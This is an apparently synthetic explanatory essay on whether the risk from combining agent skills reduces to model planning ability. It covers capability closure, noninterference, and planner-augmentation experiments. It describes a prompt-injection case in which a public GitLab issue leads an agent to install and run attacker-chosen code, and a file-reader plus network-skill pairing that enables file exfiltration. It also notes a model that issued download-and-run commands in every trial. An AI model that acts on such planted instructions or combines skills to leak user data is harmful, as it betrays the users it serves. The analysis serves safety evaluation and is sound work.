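# Does the risk from combining agent skills reduce to the planning capability of the underlying model?

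## What the claim says and what would refute it

In work on AI agents, compositional risk is the risk that skills or tools acceptable one by one allow a harmful outcome when available together. For example, one add-on for a coding assistant might let it read files on the user's computer to help with research notes, while another lets it send network requests to use an online service. Neither add-on alone lets the assistant copy a private file to a stranger's server, but the two together do. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) starts from this pair. Each add-on passes a security rule against combining file reading with sending data out, but the installed pair breaks it.

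The risk arises only when the assistant combines the two abilities, and people disagree about its source. Some attribute it to the language model that chooses and orders the tools, in which case a general test of planning could put an upper bound on the risk from every combination. Others think particular combinations add capability that no test of the model alone would predict. The dispute is hard to settle as stated, because "the risk reduces to planning" can mean several different claims, some much stronger than others.

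### Models, harnesses, tools and skills

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model inside a harness, the software that shows the model its tools, runs its actions, returns the results and manages its context (the text available to the model at a given moment). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. Many papers call the harness a "scaffold", but Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the output format, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model.

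A tool is a callable program or service through which a model acts or obtains information, such as a shell, a search engine or a solver. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an agent loads while working. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, likens tools to system calls and skills to library routines. A tool performs a single operation, while a skill combines several steps, with conditions for when to start and stop. The survey also distinguishes a skill from a plan, which an agent typically draws up for a single task. According to *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a skill works only through a harness that puts its instructions in the model's context, and is neither part of the model's weights nor an executable tool. An agent's toolset is all the skills and tools available to it in one session.

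Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* that the skill format appeared in October 2025, became an open standard and now works in products such as Claude Code and Cursor. They describe a cycle in which the agent decides which skill to call, the skill runs, and the agent reasons about the output before deciding again. The agent carries material from one skill to the next, but permission checks cover each skill separately and never the combination.

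Their leading example pairs a skill that inspects projects on GitLab, a site for hosting code, with a skill that installs and runs a project. An attacker writes instructions in a public GitLab issue. The agent reads the issue with the first skill and follows the instructions, using the second skill to install and run a project the attacker chose. Both skills had passed their marketplace's security review.

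### Why evaluators want a test of the model alone

Assessors often have to evaluate a model before anyone knows what tools it will have. In the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to providers of the most advanced models, not to the AI systems built on them. Signatories commit to a full risk assessment at least before they place a model on the market. The assessment should consider other software the model may be integrated into, but only "as reasonably foreseeable". Providers can't easily foresee that a user will install two particular add-ons together, especially if unrelated developers publish them a year later.

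An evaluator also cannot test every combination. In June 2026, according to Li, Fu and colleagues, the marketplace ClawHub hosted over 65,000 skills, and SkillsMP, an index of public code, listed over 1.9 million skill files. ClawHub's skills alone form about 2.1 billion pairs, not counting groups of three, and new skills keep arriving. Some pairs do matter. Wang and colleagues scanned part of ClawHub and flagged 47,075 pairs of individually safe skills, though a human audit of a sample upheld only about one in five flagged hits.

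If a planning score set an upper limit on what a model could do with any set of tools, an evaluator could test the model alone, once, before release, and the catalogue could grow without new tests.

### Route, planning and disposition

Combined tools can cause harm only if a route to the harmful outcome exists, the model finds it, and the model does not refuse to take it. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

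Whether a route exists depends on the toolset and its surroundings. The reachable set is everything that some sequence of the available actions could achieve, whether or not a given model would find the sequence. Classical AI planning, to which Jiang and colleagues relate skills, has a precise way to express the idea. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which hold afterwards. An outcome is reachable if some chain of actions leads to it and each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes. To send out a private file, the agent must have the file's contents and must have access to the network. The file reader supplies the contents and the network skill supplies the access, so the outcome is in the reachable set of the pair and in the reachable set of neither skill alone. (Spera has proved in an abstract model that safety need not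 carry over from parts to whole.)

Real skills connect less neatly. Li, Fu and colleagues draw a link from one skill to another only if four things hold: the receiving skill accepts the type of data that the sending skill produces, the agent can see the output, the agent can control the input, and the skills' own files contain evidence for this. They map reachability, or at least a set of necessary conditions for it, and deliberately do not predict whether a model would decide to use the link.

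Planning capability is how well a model chooses and orders actions to reach a goal, as distinct from knowing facts or carrying out single steps. A model can miss a reachable outcome for reasons that have little to do with planning, such as not knowing the request format an online service expects or getting one command wrong in an otherwise sound sequence. A general capability score combines all of these abilities, so a correlation between such a score and success with tools is weak evidence about planning.

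Disposition is whether a model will attempt something it is able to do, so refusal is a matter of disposition rather than capability. Wang and colleagues gave three Claude models the same direct request to download a program and run it, alongside the same three pairs of skills, in nine trials per model. Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in every trial. Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in the other. The models differed in willingness, since the task took only two commands and every model had a shell in which to issue them. Haiku's result therefore doesn't show that it is the best planner of the three.

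An agent can also have a harmful disposition without having a harmful aim. In the GitLab case, the agent is trying to do its job but goes wrong because it treats text in a public issue as instructions.

The EU code makes a similar distinction. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it requires providers to consider a model's propensities and affordances as well as its capabilities. Propensities correspond to disposition, and affordances correspond roughly to the routes that a model's surroundings leave open.

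A new skill can act on any of the three conditions. It can open a route that did not exist, as in the opening case. It can write down steps that the model would otherwise have had to work out, which makes an existing route easier to find. Or its wording can make a doubtful request look routine, which changes what the model is willing to do. If an agent already has a shell and an internet connection, another skill probably opens few new routes, because a shell can already do most things, and mainly saves the model planning. This is a problem for the view that the risk depends only on the model's planning capability, because the amount of planning a harmful outcome requires depends partly on the toolset.

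### Prediction, ranking and limit

Let P(*m*) be a planning score for each model *m*, measured without reference to any particular toolset. Let C(*m*, *T*) be what an agent built on *m* can do with toolset *T*, for instance its success rate on some harmful task, with the harness held constant and refusals set aside. "The risk reduces to planning" can then mean any of the following.

| Claim | In words | In symbols | What would refute it |
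|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | For a known toolset, a model's planning score predicts what the agent can do. | For each *T* there is a curve f with C(*m*, *T*) ≈ f(P(*m*)). | Models with equal scores and the same toolset differ widely, and do so again on repetition. |
| Ranking | A better planner is at least as capable as a worse one under every toolset. | If P(*a*) ≥ P(*b*), then C(*a*, *T*) ≥ C(*b*, *T*) for every *T*. | Under one toolset, the worse planner reliably does better. |
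| Limit | A planning score sets a ceiling on what the agent can do, whatever tools anyone adds. | C(*m*, *T*) ≤ L(P(*m*)) for every *T*. | One toolset takes a model above the ceiling for its score. |

The ranking claim implies the prediction claim. If two models have equal scores, each must be at least as capable as the other, so they are equally capable. With any given toolset, the score therefore determines the agent's capability, which never falls as the score rises. An evaluator would still have to test several models with that toolset to learn how capability varies with the score. The prediction claim does not imply the ranking claim, because it allows exceptions. A score could account for most of the differences among fifty models even if a few pairs were in the wrong order.

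Neither the ranking claim nor the prediction claim implies a ceiling on success rates. Suppose someone publishes a script that carries out an entire attack on a single command. Every model that can issue the command now succeeds every time. The ranking claim still holds because the models are tied, and the prediction claim still holds with a flat curve at 100%, but no ceiling below 100% does. The limit claim also implies neither of the others, because models with equal planning scores could have very different success rates below the ceiling.

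Evaluators need the limit claim because only a ceiling covers skills that nobody has written yet. The prediction claim helps only someone who knows the toolset, and nobody knows it before release. The ranking claim would save some work. If an evaluator found that the best planner could not carry out an attack with a certain toolset, they could rule out that attack for every worse planner with the same toolset. But they would have to repeat the test for each new toolset.

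This claim is also by far the hardest of the three to support. It covers all possible toolsets, so tests with existing ones cannot establish it, and a single counterexample would refute it. Supporting it would require a general reason why tools cannot substitute for planning. The ceiling must also be stated in advance and be lower than the level of harm that worries the evaluator, since a ceiling of 100% is true of every model and therefore useless.

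A defender of the limit claim can fairly reply that the attack script contains a plan, and that a solver also plans, since it searches for a sequence of steps by itself. If tools with built-in planning are excluded, the counterexample does not refute the claim. But testing the claim then requires inspecting the toolset to see how much planning it contains, as well as testing the model. The exclusion is especially problematic for skills, because most of them consist of written-out procedures.

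The other two claims need different tests. The prediction claim is statistical, so one odd pair of models does not refute it. The fair test is whether, for models not used to fit the curve, the planning score predicts results better than the toolset alone does. A single reversal does refute the ranking claim, provided that both models ran in the same harness, there were enough trials, and the figures measure ability. Haiku's nine completed sequences to Opus's none are not such a reversal, because that count of harmful actions reflects a difference in disposition rather than ability.

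### Interactions and the choice of scale

Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers add a skill to several models and find that some gain more than others. This is an interaction, meaning that the combined effect of the model and the skill differs from the sum of their separate effects. Two skills can also interact. The size of an interaction, and even its direction, can depend on the unit of measurement, as the invented figures in this table illustrate. An interaction is therefore not always a sign of capability that neither the model nor the skill accounts for.

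| Invented example | Success without the skill | Success with the skill | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 30% | 20 | 1.35 |
| Strong model | 50% | 75% | 25 | 1.10 |

The strong model gains more in percentage points, but the weak model gains more in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. The weak model's ratio of successes to failures rises almost fourfold, from 1:9 to 3:7, while the strong model's rises threefold, from 1:1 to 3:1. Both calculations are correct. A third scale that also preserves the order of the four results would make the gains equal, and the interaction would vanish.

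Psychologists have long known about this problem. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered a hypothetical memory experiment in which recall seemed to fade faster in one condition than in another. He tried four curves relating the quality of the stored memory to the chance of a correct answer. The interaction in memory quality remained under two of the curves, disappeared under another and reversed under the last. The experimenter sees only the answers and seldom knows which curve is right. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, explain that an apparent interaction may be two separate effects that add up, observed through a measure that is not linear in the underlying quantity.

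*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) repeats an everyday example from Loftus. On a 100 km drive, the same 10 km/h increase in speed saves 30 minutes if the driver was going 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if the driver was going 60 km/h.

The same thing happens with published scores for agents. Li, Liu and colleagues report each model's gain from skills both in percentage points and as a share of its failure rate without skills. In the OpenHands harness, Kimi K2.6 gained 20.6 points and GPT-5.5, the stronger model, gained 15.8. As a share of failures, GPT-5.5 gained slightly more, 32.6% against 31.0%. For this pair, whether skills help the stronger model less depends on which measure is used.

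Some interactions remain on any scale that keeps higher success rates above lower ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a skill takes model A from 40% to 50% and model B from 30% to 60%. Any such scale must place 40 above 30 and 60 above 50, so A still leads without the skill, B still leads with it, and B still gains more. This pattern is called a crossover, and it refutes the ranking claim if A is the better planner. Loftus used the word more broadly, to include a treatment that helps one group and harms another. A skill that raised a strong model from 60% to 70% and lowered a weak one from 30% to 20% would be a crossover in his sense, and no such rescaling would remove it. But the strong model leads both with and without the skill, so this kind of crossover doesn't refute the ranking claim.

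The ranking of two models sometimes reverses when they are given skills. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 45.7% of the tasks of Li, Liu and colleagues in OpenHands, and the open model GLM 5.1 passed 32.7%. With skills, GLM 5.1 passed 58.4% and Opus 4.8 passed 54.1%. This suggests the claim may be wrong but does not refute it. A lead of 4.3 points over 87 tasks is small, and the pass rate without skills depends on knowledge and execution as well as planning, so it does not establish which model plans better.

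In the opening case, the rate at which private files leave the machine is zero with no skills, with the file reader alone and with the network skill alone. If the rate is 60% with both skills, they interact on every scale, because neither has any effect alone. But if each skill alone gave a rate of 1%, a suitable scale could make their effects add up. A few trials in which no files leave cannot distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of 1%. An analysis of the reachable set can, because an outcome with no route to it has a rate of exactly zero for every model.

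The limit claim can fail even when the skill and the model don't interact. Suppose a skill adds 20 percentage points to every model's success rate. The effects of the model and the skill then simply add up in percentage points, the models stay in the same order, and a planning score predicts success as well with the skill as without it. But a model that succeeds 10% of the time without the skill would succeed 30% of the time with it, even if an evaluator had cleared the model because its success rate was not expected to exceed 25%.

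## Formal models of combined capabilities

Given an agent's starting capabilities and the rules by which some capabilities lead to others, a short program can compute every capability the agent can reach. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models AI agents this way. A capability is anything a system can do or obtain, such as recognising speech or querying a database. Each rule has a set of preconditions, *S*, and a set of results, *T*, and makes everything in *T* available only when everything in *S* is present. Spera calls this structure a capability hypergraph. Each capability is a point, and each rule is an arrow that, unlike an arrow in an ordinary graph, can start from several points together.

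The closure of a starting set *A*, written cl(*A*), is the smallest set that contains *A* and the results of every rule whose preconditions it contains. It is the model's version of the reachable set. Spera illustrates it with software that books a trip to Paris, using twelve capabilities and eight rules. The software starts with two capabilities, reading the traveller's request and looking up their profile, and applying the rules adds the other ten in five rounds. The last to be added is a discounted package, which requires a flight booking, a hotel booking and an insurance policy together.

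### Computing a closure by hand

The file reader and the network skill from the opening case make a smaller example. The rules here are invented.

| Rule | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | File reader | File contents |
| 2 | Network skill | Outside connection |
| 3 | File contents | Saved password |
| 4 | File contents, outside connection | Copied file |
| 5 | Saved password, outside connection | Account login |

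"Copied file" and "account login" are both harmful. "Copied file" means a private file has reached a stranger's server, and "account login" means the agent has entered one of the user's online accounts.

Spera's algorithm gives each rule a counter, which starts at the number of its preconditions, and keeps a queue of capabilities that it has reached but not yet processed. It takes a capability from the queue and lowers the counter of every rule that has that capability as a precondition. When a counter reaches zero, the rule fires and any new capabilities it produces join the queue. With both skills installed, the algorithm runs as follows.

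| Capability processed | Counters that fall | Newly reached | Left in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reader | Rule 1 to 0 | File contents | Network skill, file contents |
| Network skill | Rule 2 to 0 | Outside connection | File contents, outside connection |
| File contents | Rule 3 to 0, rule 4 to 1 | Saved password | Outside connection, saved password |
| Outside connection | Rule 4 to 0, rule 5 to 1 | Copied file | Saved password, copied file |
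| Saved password | Rule 5 to 0 | Account login | Copied file, account login |
| Copied file | None | None | Account login |
| Account login | None | None | None |

All seven capabilities are in the closure. Neither skill alone leads to a harmful outcome. The run with only the file reader ends after the file contents and the saved password, and the run with only the network skill ends after the outside connection.

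The computation is fast because each capability enters the queue at most once and each counter falls at most once per precondition. With *n* capabilities, *m* rules and at most *k* preconditions per rule, the number of steps grows no faster than *n* + *mk*. In the example, the counters fall a total of seven times.

### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

Spera's central theorem is that safety is non-compositional, meaning that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is unsafe. The proof needs only three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and a forbidden *f*, and one rule that produces *f* when *u*₁ and *u*₂ are both present. The rule never fires for an agent that has only *u*₁ or only *u*₂, so the closures are {*u*₁} and {*u*₂}. Neither contains *f*, so both sets are safe. The rule does fire for the union {*u*₁, *u*₂}, so its closure contains *f* and the union is unsafe.

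The failure cannot happen if every rule has a single precondition. Any capability in the closure of a union then has a chain of rules leading back to one starting capability. That starting capability belongs to one of the two sets, so the final capability is already in that set's closure. The closure of the union is therefore the union of the two separate closures, and if neither contains *f*, the union's closure doesn't either.

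Adding a point that stands for "has both *u*₁ and *u*₂" to an ordinary graph does not fully capture a joint precondition, because the point must become available exactly when both capabilities are present, and no arrow from a single point can express that. Spera does not present the underlying mathematics as new. The same behaviour appears in systems of logical if-then rules, and security researchers have for decades studied attackers who combine permissions.

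In this model, removing a capability never makes a safe set unsafe, because it cannot enlarge the set's closure. Every unsafe set therefore contains a minimal unsafe set, one that becomes safe if it loses any single member. An evaluator could in principle list all the minimal unsafe sets once and check each new toolset against the list.

Deciding whether a given set of capabilities is minimal and unsafe is easy as Spera defines the problem. Spera states that it is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method is likely to exist. But the evaluator can compute the closure of the set, then the closure with each member left out in turn. For a set of twenty capabilities, that takes 21 runs of a fast algorithm. This argument is not in the paper. Listing every minimal unsafe set is harder because there can be so many. If an attack needs ten ingredients and either of two skills can supply each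 one, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, minimal unsafe combinations of skills. With thirty ingredients there are over a billion.

### Whether gains diminish as the toolset grows

Another of Spera's theorems would, if true, make combinations much easier to assess. Let f(*B*) be the number of capabilities that become reachable when an agent that already has *A* also receives *B*, so that f(*B*) = |cl(*A* ∪ *B*)| − |cl(*A*)|. The theorem is that f is submodular, which means it has diminishing returns. Adding a capability to *B* never increases f(*B*) by more than adding it to a subset of *B* would increase f of that subset. In symbols, f(*X*) + f(*Y*) ≥ f(*X* ∪ *Y*) + f(*X* ∩ *Y*) for all *X* and *Y*. An evaluator could then measure the gain from each skill separately and add up the gains to get an upper bound on the gain from any combination.

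The three-capability example contradicts this theorem, as the following check, which is not in Spera's paper, shows. Suppose *A* and its closure are both empty. Adding *u*₁ or *u*₂ alone makes only that capability reachable, but adding both makes three reachable, because *f* then becomes reachable too. The two additions have nothing in common, so submodularity would require 1 + 1 ≥ 3 + 0, which is false.

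Spera derives diminishing returns from three general properties of closure: it contains the starting set, it never shrinks when the starting set grows, and applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. The example has all three properties but not diminishing returns, so the properties do not guarantee diminishing returns.

The error also undermines a guarantee that Spera derives from the theorem. It concerns an agent that acquires capabilities one at a time, always taking the one with the largest immediate gain. According to the paper, this greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. Suppose that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together unlock ten further capabilities, while *w*₁ and *w*₂ each unlock one further capability alone. With room for two additions, the greedy method takes *w*₁ and *w*₂ and gains four capabilities, when *u*₁ and *u*₂ would have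 gained twelve. An auditor who added skills one at a time and looked for large jumps would also miss such a pair, because neither skill produces a large jump alone. The non-compositionality theorem still holds because it does not depend on submodularity.

### An older result from computer security

Security researchers met a similar problem in the 1980s, in computers that hold both secret and public data. A system has the property of non-interference if nothing that users with access to secrets do affects what other users see. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) traces the original definition to Goguen and Meseguer. That definition covered only deterministic systems, which always respond to the same inputs in the same way, and Daryl McCullough extended it to other systems. His version requires that when secret inputs are inserted or deleted in the record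 of any possible run, changing only the secret outputs can turn the altered record into a valid run. The public part stays the same, so someone who sees only that part cannot tell which secret inputs occurred.

McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, considered whether non-interference survives when secure systems are connected, and in general it does not. McLean, in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, shows that it survives when one system passes its output to another, but not in general when outputs also return as inputs. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that non-interference survives when there is no such feedback.

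A standard example is a device with two secret input bits, *a* and *b*, which also draws a random bit *r*. Its public output is *a* ⊕ *b* ⊕ *r*, where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. Its secret output is *r*. As long as *b* does not depend on *r*, the public output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever *a* is, so it reveals nothing about *a*. A second device copies the secret output *r* back into the secret input *b*. It has no public output, so it is also secure alone. When the two are connected, *b* equals *r* and the public output becomes *a* ⊕ *r* ⊕ *r*, which equals *a*, so the secret leaks without anyone choosing or ordering any steps.

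Agents have feedback of this kind, since each skill's output can shape the next call. The theorems on non-interference show that combined parts can fail even when no intelligent planner connects them. Because the theorems concern precisely specified systems, they don't show that any particular pair of skills is dangerous.

Some stricter properties hold for a combined system whenever they hold for each of its parts. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one, called restrictiveness. This suggests a qualification to Spera's claim that checks on separate components are structurally insufficient, because whether they suffice depends on what they require.

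A strict enough check also works in Spera's own model, although the paper does not draw this conclusion. In the file example, a reviewer could reject every skill that supplies network access or an outside connection, or that directly copies files out or logs in to accounts. No combination of the remaining skills could then reach either harmful outcome.

The general method is to choose a set of blocked capabilities that includes all the forbidden ones. Every rule that produces a blocked capability must also have at least one blocked precondition. A toolset that starts without any blocked capability can then never reach one, because the first one to appear would require another to be present already. The same is true of two such toolsets combined. However, the reviewer must also reject every network skill that would have been harmless in the toolset where a user installed it.

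### How much planning a route requires

Spera proves that a plan for reaching a goal exists exactly when the goal lies in the closure. The first action in any plan uses only starting capabilities, so its results are in the closure. Each later action uses only those capabilities and earlier results, so its results are in the closure too. Conversely, the order in which rules fire during the computation is a plan. In the file example, the plan is to read the file, open the connection and copy the file out. The computation also finds the saved password, which the plan doesn't need.

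Finding some plan takes no foresight, because no action removes anything the agent might need later. A program that keeps trying every available rule therefore cannot make the goal unreachable. A better planner has no advantage in reaching the goal over a model that can do this, so whether the agent can cause the harm depends on the rules and the starting set.

The three claims about planning scores have the same outcome here as with the published attack script. The prediction and ranking claims hold only because all such models tie, and the limit claim fails.

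Short plans are harder to find than long ones, even in this model. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) shows that deciding whether a plan with at most a given number of actions exists is NP-complete, even if each action requires one thing and adds one thing. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case. This problem is hard because one early action may serve several later ones, and the planner must choose the smallest set of early actions that serves them all. An agent with a limit on its actions or its context could therefore benefit from better planning even when no action removes anything.

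### Actions that use things up or undo them

In Spera's model, an agent never loses a capability once it has it. But many real actions use something up or undo earlier progress. For example, an access code may work only once, or a failed login may lock an account. Suppose an agent has one single-use code, which it can use either to read a protected file or to open an outside connection. The model's closure contains both the file contents and the connection, and therefore also the copied file. In reality, the agent can get either the contents or the connection but not both, so it cannot copy the file out.

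The planning language STRIPS can express such cases. Its actions can delete conditions as well as add them, and can require that a condition be absent. Bylander shows that deciding whether a plan exists is then PSPACE-complete in general. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Computer scientists generally believe, without proof, that no method solves all of them quickly.

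Bylander's proof turns a computer program into a planning problem. Conditions record the symbol in each memory cell, the program's current state and its position in memory. Actions simulate each step of the program by deleting the old symbol and state and adding the new ones. A plan can reach the goal exactly when the program accepts its input. Deciding whether a plan exists is therefore as hard as predicting the result of any program that runs in limited memory. The problem stays this hard even when each action has at most two effects and at most two preconditions, which can only require that a condition be true.

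Deletions also allow plans to become very long. Without them, every useful action adds at least one new condition, so a problem with 30 conditions never needs more than 30 actions. If actions can delete conditions, a plan may have to re-establish the same conditions repeatedly in different combinations, and the general upper limit rises to just under 2³⁰ actions, which is more than a billion.

The difficulty depends on quite specific features of the actions, as Bylander's results show.

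| What actions can do | Does any plan exist? | Does a plan within a given length exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Require things to be present and add things, as in Spera's model | Fast to decide | NP-complete |
| Require things to be present or absent and add things | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Require things to be present and have one effect, adding or deleting | Fast to decide | NP-complete |
| Require things to be present or absent and have any number of effects, adding or deleting | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

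Problems in the second row are hard because an early choice can rule out a later one. For example, an online service might let a new user take either of two free trials, but not both. Problems in the third row are easy even though actions can delete things, because the planner can first add everything it needs and then delete whatever the goal requires to be absent.

When actions can undo one another, an outcome may be reachable even though a given model can't work out how to reach it. The model's planning ability can then limit the risk, as the view that risk depends on planning would predict. But Bylander's results describe the worst cases and do not show that typical agent tasks are hard. He also cites his own earlier work showing that most problems can be solved efficiently under certain assumptions about which problems occur.

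Even then, a skill that packages a long route as a single command, as the attack script does, removes the bottleneck without enlarging the reachable set. (There are also proofs that tools extend what a model can solve.)

The closure is still useful when actions delete things. If actions only ever require things to be present, deletions can remove options but never create them, so anything outside the closure is still unreachable, although some things inside it may be unreachable too. If an action requires something to be absent, such as an active alarm, the evaluator can treat "alarm off" as a separate capability, and the same argument applies. An evaluator can therefore quickly rule out any outcome outside the closure, even when deciding exactly which outcomes are reachable would be very slow.

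### How often tools have joint preconditions

How much the non-compositionality theorem matters in practice depends on how often tools depend on each other jointly. Spera examined 900 trajectories, or records of the tools involved in a task, and found joint preconditions in 42.6% of them (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The share was 47.4% in the 500 trajectories from ToolBench G3, a public set of agent runs with many online services, and 36.5% in the 400 from TaskBench.

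TaskBench supplies graphs of the tools that each task depends on, and Spera used these as labels. ToolBench has no such graphs, so a program inferred the dependencies. It counted a joint precondition when a run contained all the candidate preconditions of a capability and no chain of single-precondition rules could account for that capability. Two people also labelled 50 of the ToolBench runs by hand. Their agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

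That agreement shows that two people understood the labels in much the same way, but it does not measure the program's error rate. Spera acknowledges that the program may count too many joint preconditions or too few. Requirements are hard to infer from records of use, since an agent may, for example, check both a map and a weather forecast before suggesting a walk when either would have been enough. Spera plans to repeat the analysis on two more datasets, where independent labels would make it possible to measure errors directly, but the paper lists those results as pending.

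Even if the figure is accurate, it concerns ordinary tasks, such as combining search results from several services. It supports the claim that rules with several preconditions are common enough for a model of agents to need them. It does not mean that 42.6% of tool combinations are dangerous, and Spera does not claim this.

### Which rules are real and whether a model finds the route

If the list of rules is missing one, computing the closure can classify a dangerous toolset as safe. A rule that does not hold in practice causes false alarms. Studies measuring public skill registries have adopted this framing, and they have to infer the rules from the skills' code and descriptions. Spera's open problems include learning rules, with known reliability, from records of agent activity.

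The answer also depends on how finely the evaluator divides capabilities. A shell that can read files and open network connections might count as one capability or several dozen. If it counts as one, and a rule leads directly from it to the copied file, the shell is unsafe by itself. If the evaluator splits it into separate functions, the same danger comes from combining them. A shell with internet access already makes most outcomes reachable, so adding a new skill may barely change the closure. The closure would then not help the evaluator decide whether to allow the skill.

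The closure also does not give a success rate. Spera's algorithm receives a complete table of rules and can try all of them. A language model has to work out many of the rules from documentation, error messages and its training, and it may stop or run out of context before it finds a sequence of actions that works. It then has to carry out each action correctly. Even with a perfect plan of ten actions, a model with an independent 90% chance of success at each one and no retries would complete the sequence only about 35% of the time.

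Spera's comparison of planners counts how often a planner fires a rule before all the preconditions are present. In records where parallel steps finished at different times, a simple workflow planner did so in 38.2% of the cases with joint preconditions. The closure algorithm never did, as the theorem guarantees. The planners were programs that worked from dependencies already extracted from the records, so the comparison does not measure how often a language model would discover those dependencies for itself.

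## Experiments that separate planning from the model

Researchers can separate planning from the rest of a model's work by attaching a program that does the planning and measuring how much more the model achieves, or by giving the model a finished plan and measuring how well the model follows it. Experiments have found that a planning program can considerably help a model that plans badly, and that models given the same plan can differ considerably in how well they do. Both results contradict the idea that an agent's capability depends only on how well its model plans.

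### Attaching a planner to GPT-4

A classical planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. It needs its input in a formal language, usually PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), which divides a problem into two files. The domain file gives the preconditions and effects of each kind of action. The problem file lists the objects, the conditions that hold at the start, and those that must hold at the end.

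In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), the language model GPT-4 wrote the problem files and the planner Fast Downward searched for the plans.

1. A human expert writes one domain file for each type of problem.
2. The model receives a sample problem in English with its problem file, followed by a new problem in English.
3. The model writes a problem file for the new problem.
4. The planner reads both files and searches for a plan.
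5. The model translates the plan back into English.

One of their examples starts with blocks b5, b3, b4, b2 and b1 stacked in that order from top to bottom. The goal is to have b3 on b5, b1 on b2 and b4 on b1, and no block may have more than one block directly on it. When GPT-4 had to plan by itself, it moved b5 to the table, b3 onto b5 and b4 to the table. It then tried to put b2 on b5, which b3 already covered. The planner's solution is the same except that b2 goes on the table.

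GPT-4 also made translation mistakes when it had no sample to copy. Its problem file for these blocks included a made-up condition, "empty", and left out that b1 was on the table. With a sample, it wrote a file that the planner could solve.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 20 tasks in each of seven domains from planning competitions. The table gives the share of tasks with a correct plan, whether or not it was the shortest. GPT-4 received a worked example in both conditions.

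| Domain | Task | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | Mix cocktails | 0% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | Rearrange blocks | 30% | 90% |
| Floortile | Paint patterns on tiles | 0% | 0% |
| Grippers | Carry objects between rooms | 50% | 100% |
| Storage | Move crates with hoists | 25% | 85% |
| Termes | Build towers | 0% | 20% |
| Tyreworld | Replace flat tyres | 15% | 90% |

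The same GPT-4 model solved 24 of the 140 tasks alone and 97 with the planner. Most of the remaining failures came from errors in the problem files. In Floortile, for example, the files left some tiles unconnected, which made the problems unsolvable. Without a sample file to copy, GPT-4 with the planner solved none of the tasks.

The planner had 200 seconds per task, and in Barman it found a plan guaranteed to be the shortest for only 20% of tasks. The 100% in the table comes from a setting that also accepts longer plans.

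These figures are out of date because they come from GPT-4 as it was in September 2023. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) reports that AoT+, a prompting method that uses no external planner, outperforms earlier methods and human baselines on planning benchmarks. A planner might therefore add much less to a current model on such small tasks. The 2023 experiment still shows that a tool can supply planning that a model lacks.

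### Running code instead of reasoning in text

A code interpreter is a more general tool than a planner, since it runs whatever program the model writes. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) studies models that alternate between reasoning in text and running code. It offers two proofs that such models can do things text-only models cannot.

One proof compares how likely a model is to produce a particular correct solution with and without access to a function that assigns a random string of *m* bits to each input. The solution must include an output of this function. The model can look up the string if it has access, but otherwise has to guess it, with probability 2⁻ᵐ of being right. If *m* is 20 and the model produces the whole solution half the time with access, it does so about once in two million attempts without access.

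The argument assumes that the model is reasonably likely to call the tool and that it could not reproduce the tool's output by reasoning, however long it reasoned. The second assumption fits a private database better than a code interpreter, because a model could in principle work through an ordinary program step by step. Lin and Xu informally extend the argument to search engines, whose results a text-only model would have to guess.

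The other proof deals with programs whose execution takes more steps than a model can write out. A model can read and write only a limited number of tokens, which are fragments of text. A loop that checks every number up to ten million takes a few dozen tokens, while writing out each check takes at least ten million. For any fixed token limit, some problem is large enough that the program fits within the limit but the written-out steps do not.

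This theorem is about strategies rather than answers. A text-only model can add up the numbers from 1 to ten million without a loop by using the formula for the sum. The program's advantage also depends on where its data come from. A system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns can have a million coefficients, which count against the model's budget if it has to type them in. The advantage is clearest when the data are already in a file that the program can read.

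In another experiment, Lin and Xu trained a version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 10,000 mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. They compared it with a text-only version on 512 of the hardest problems from the Omni-MATH collection. On a single attempt, the version with the interpreter solved 51.3% of the problems and the text-only version solved 35.9%. To include problems that a version could solve only rarely, they also counted those it solved at least once in 256 attempts, which raised the figures to 82.0% and 68.4%. Over those attempts, 15.4% of the problems were solved only by the version with the interpreter, and 1.8% only by the text-only version.

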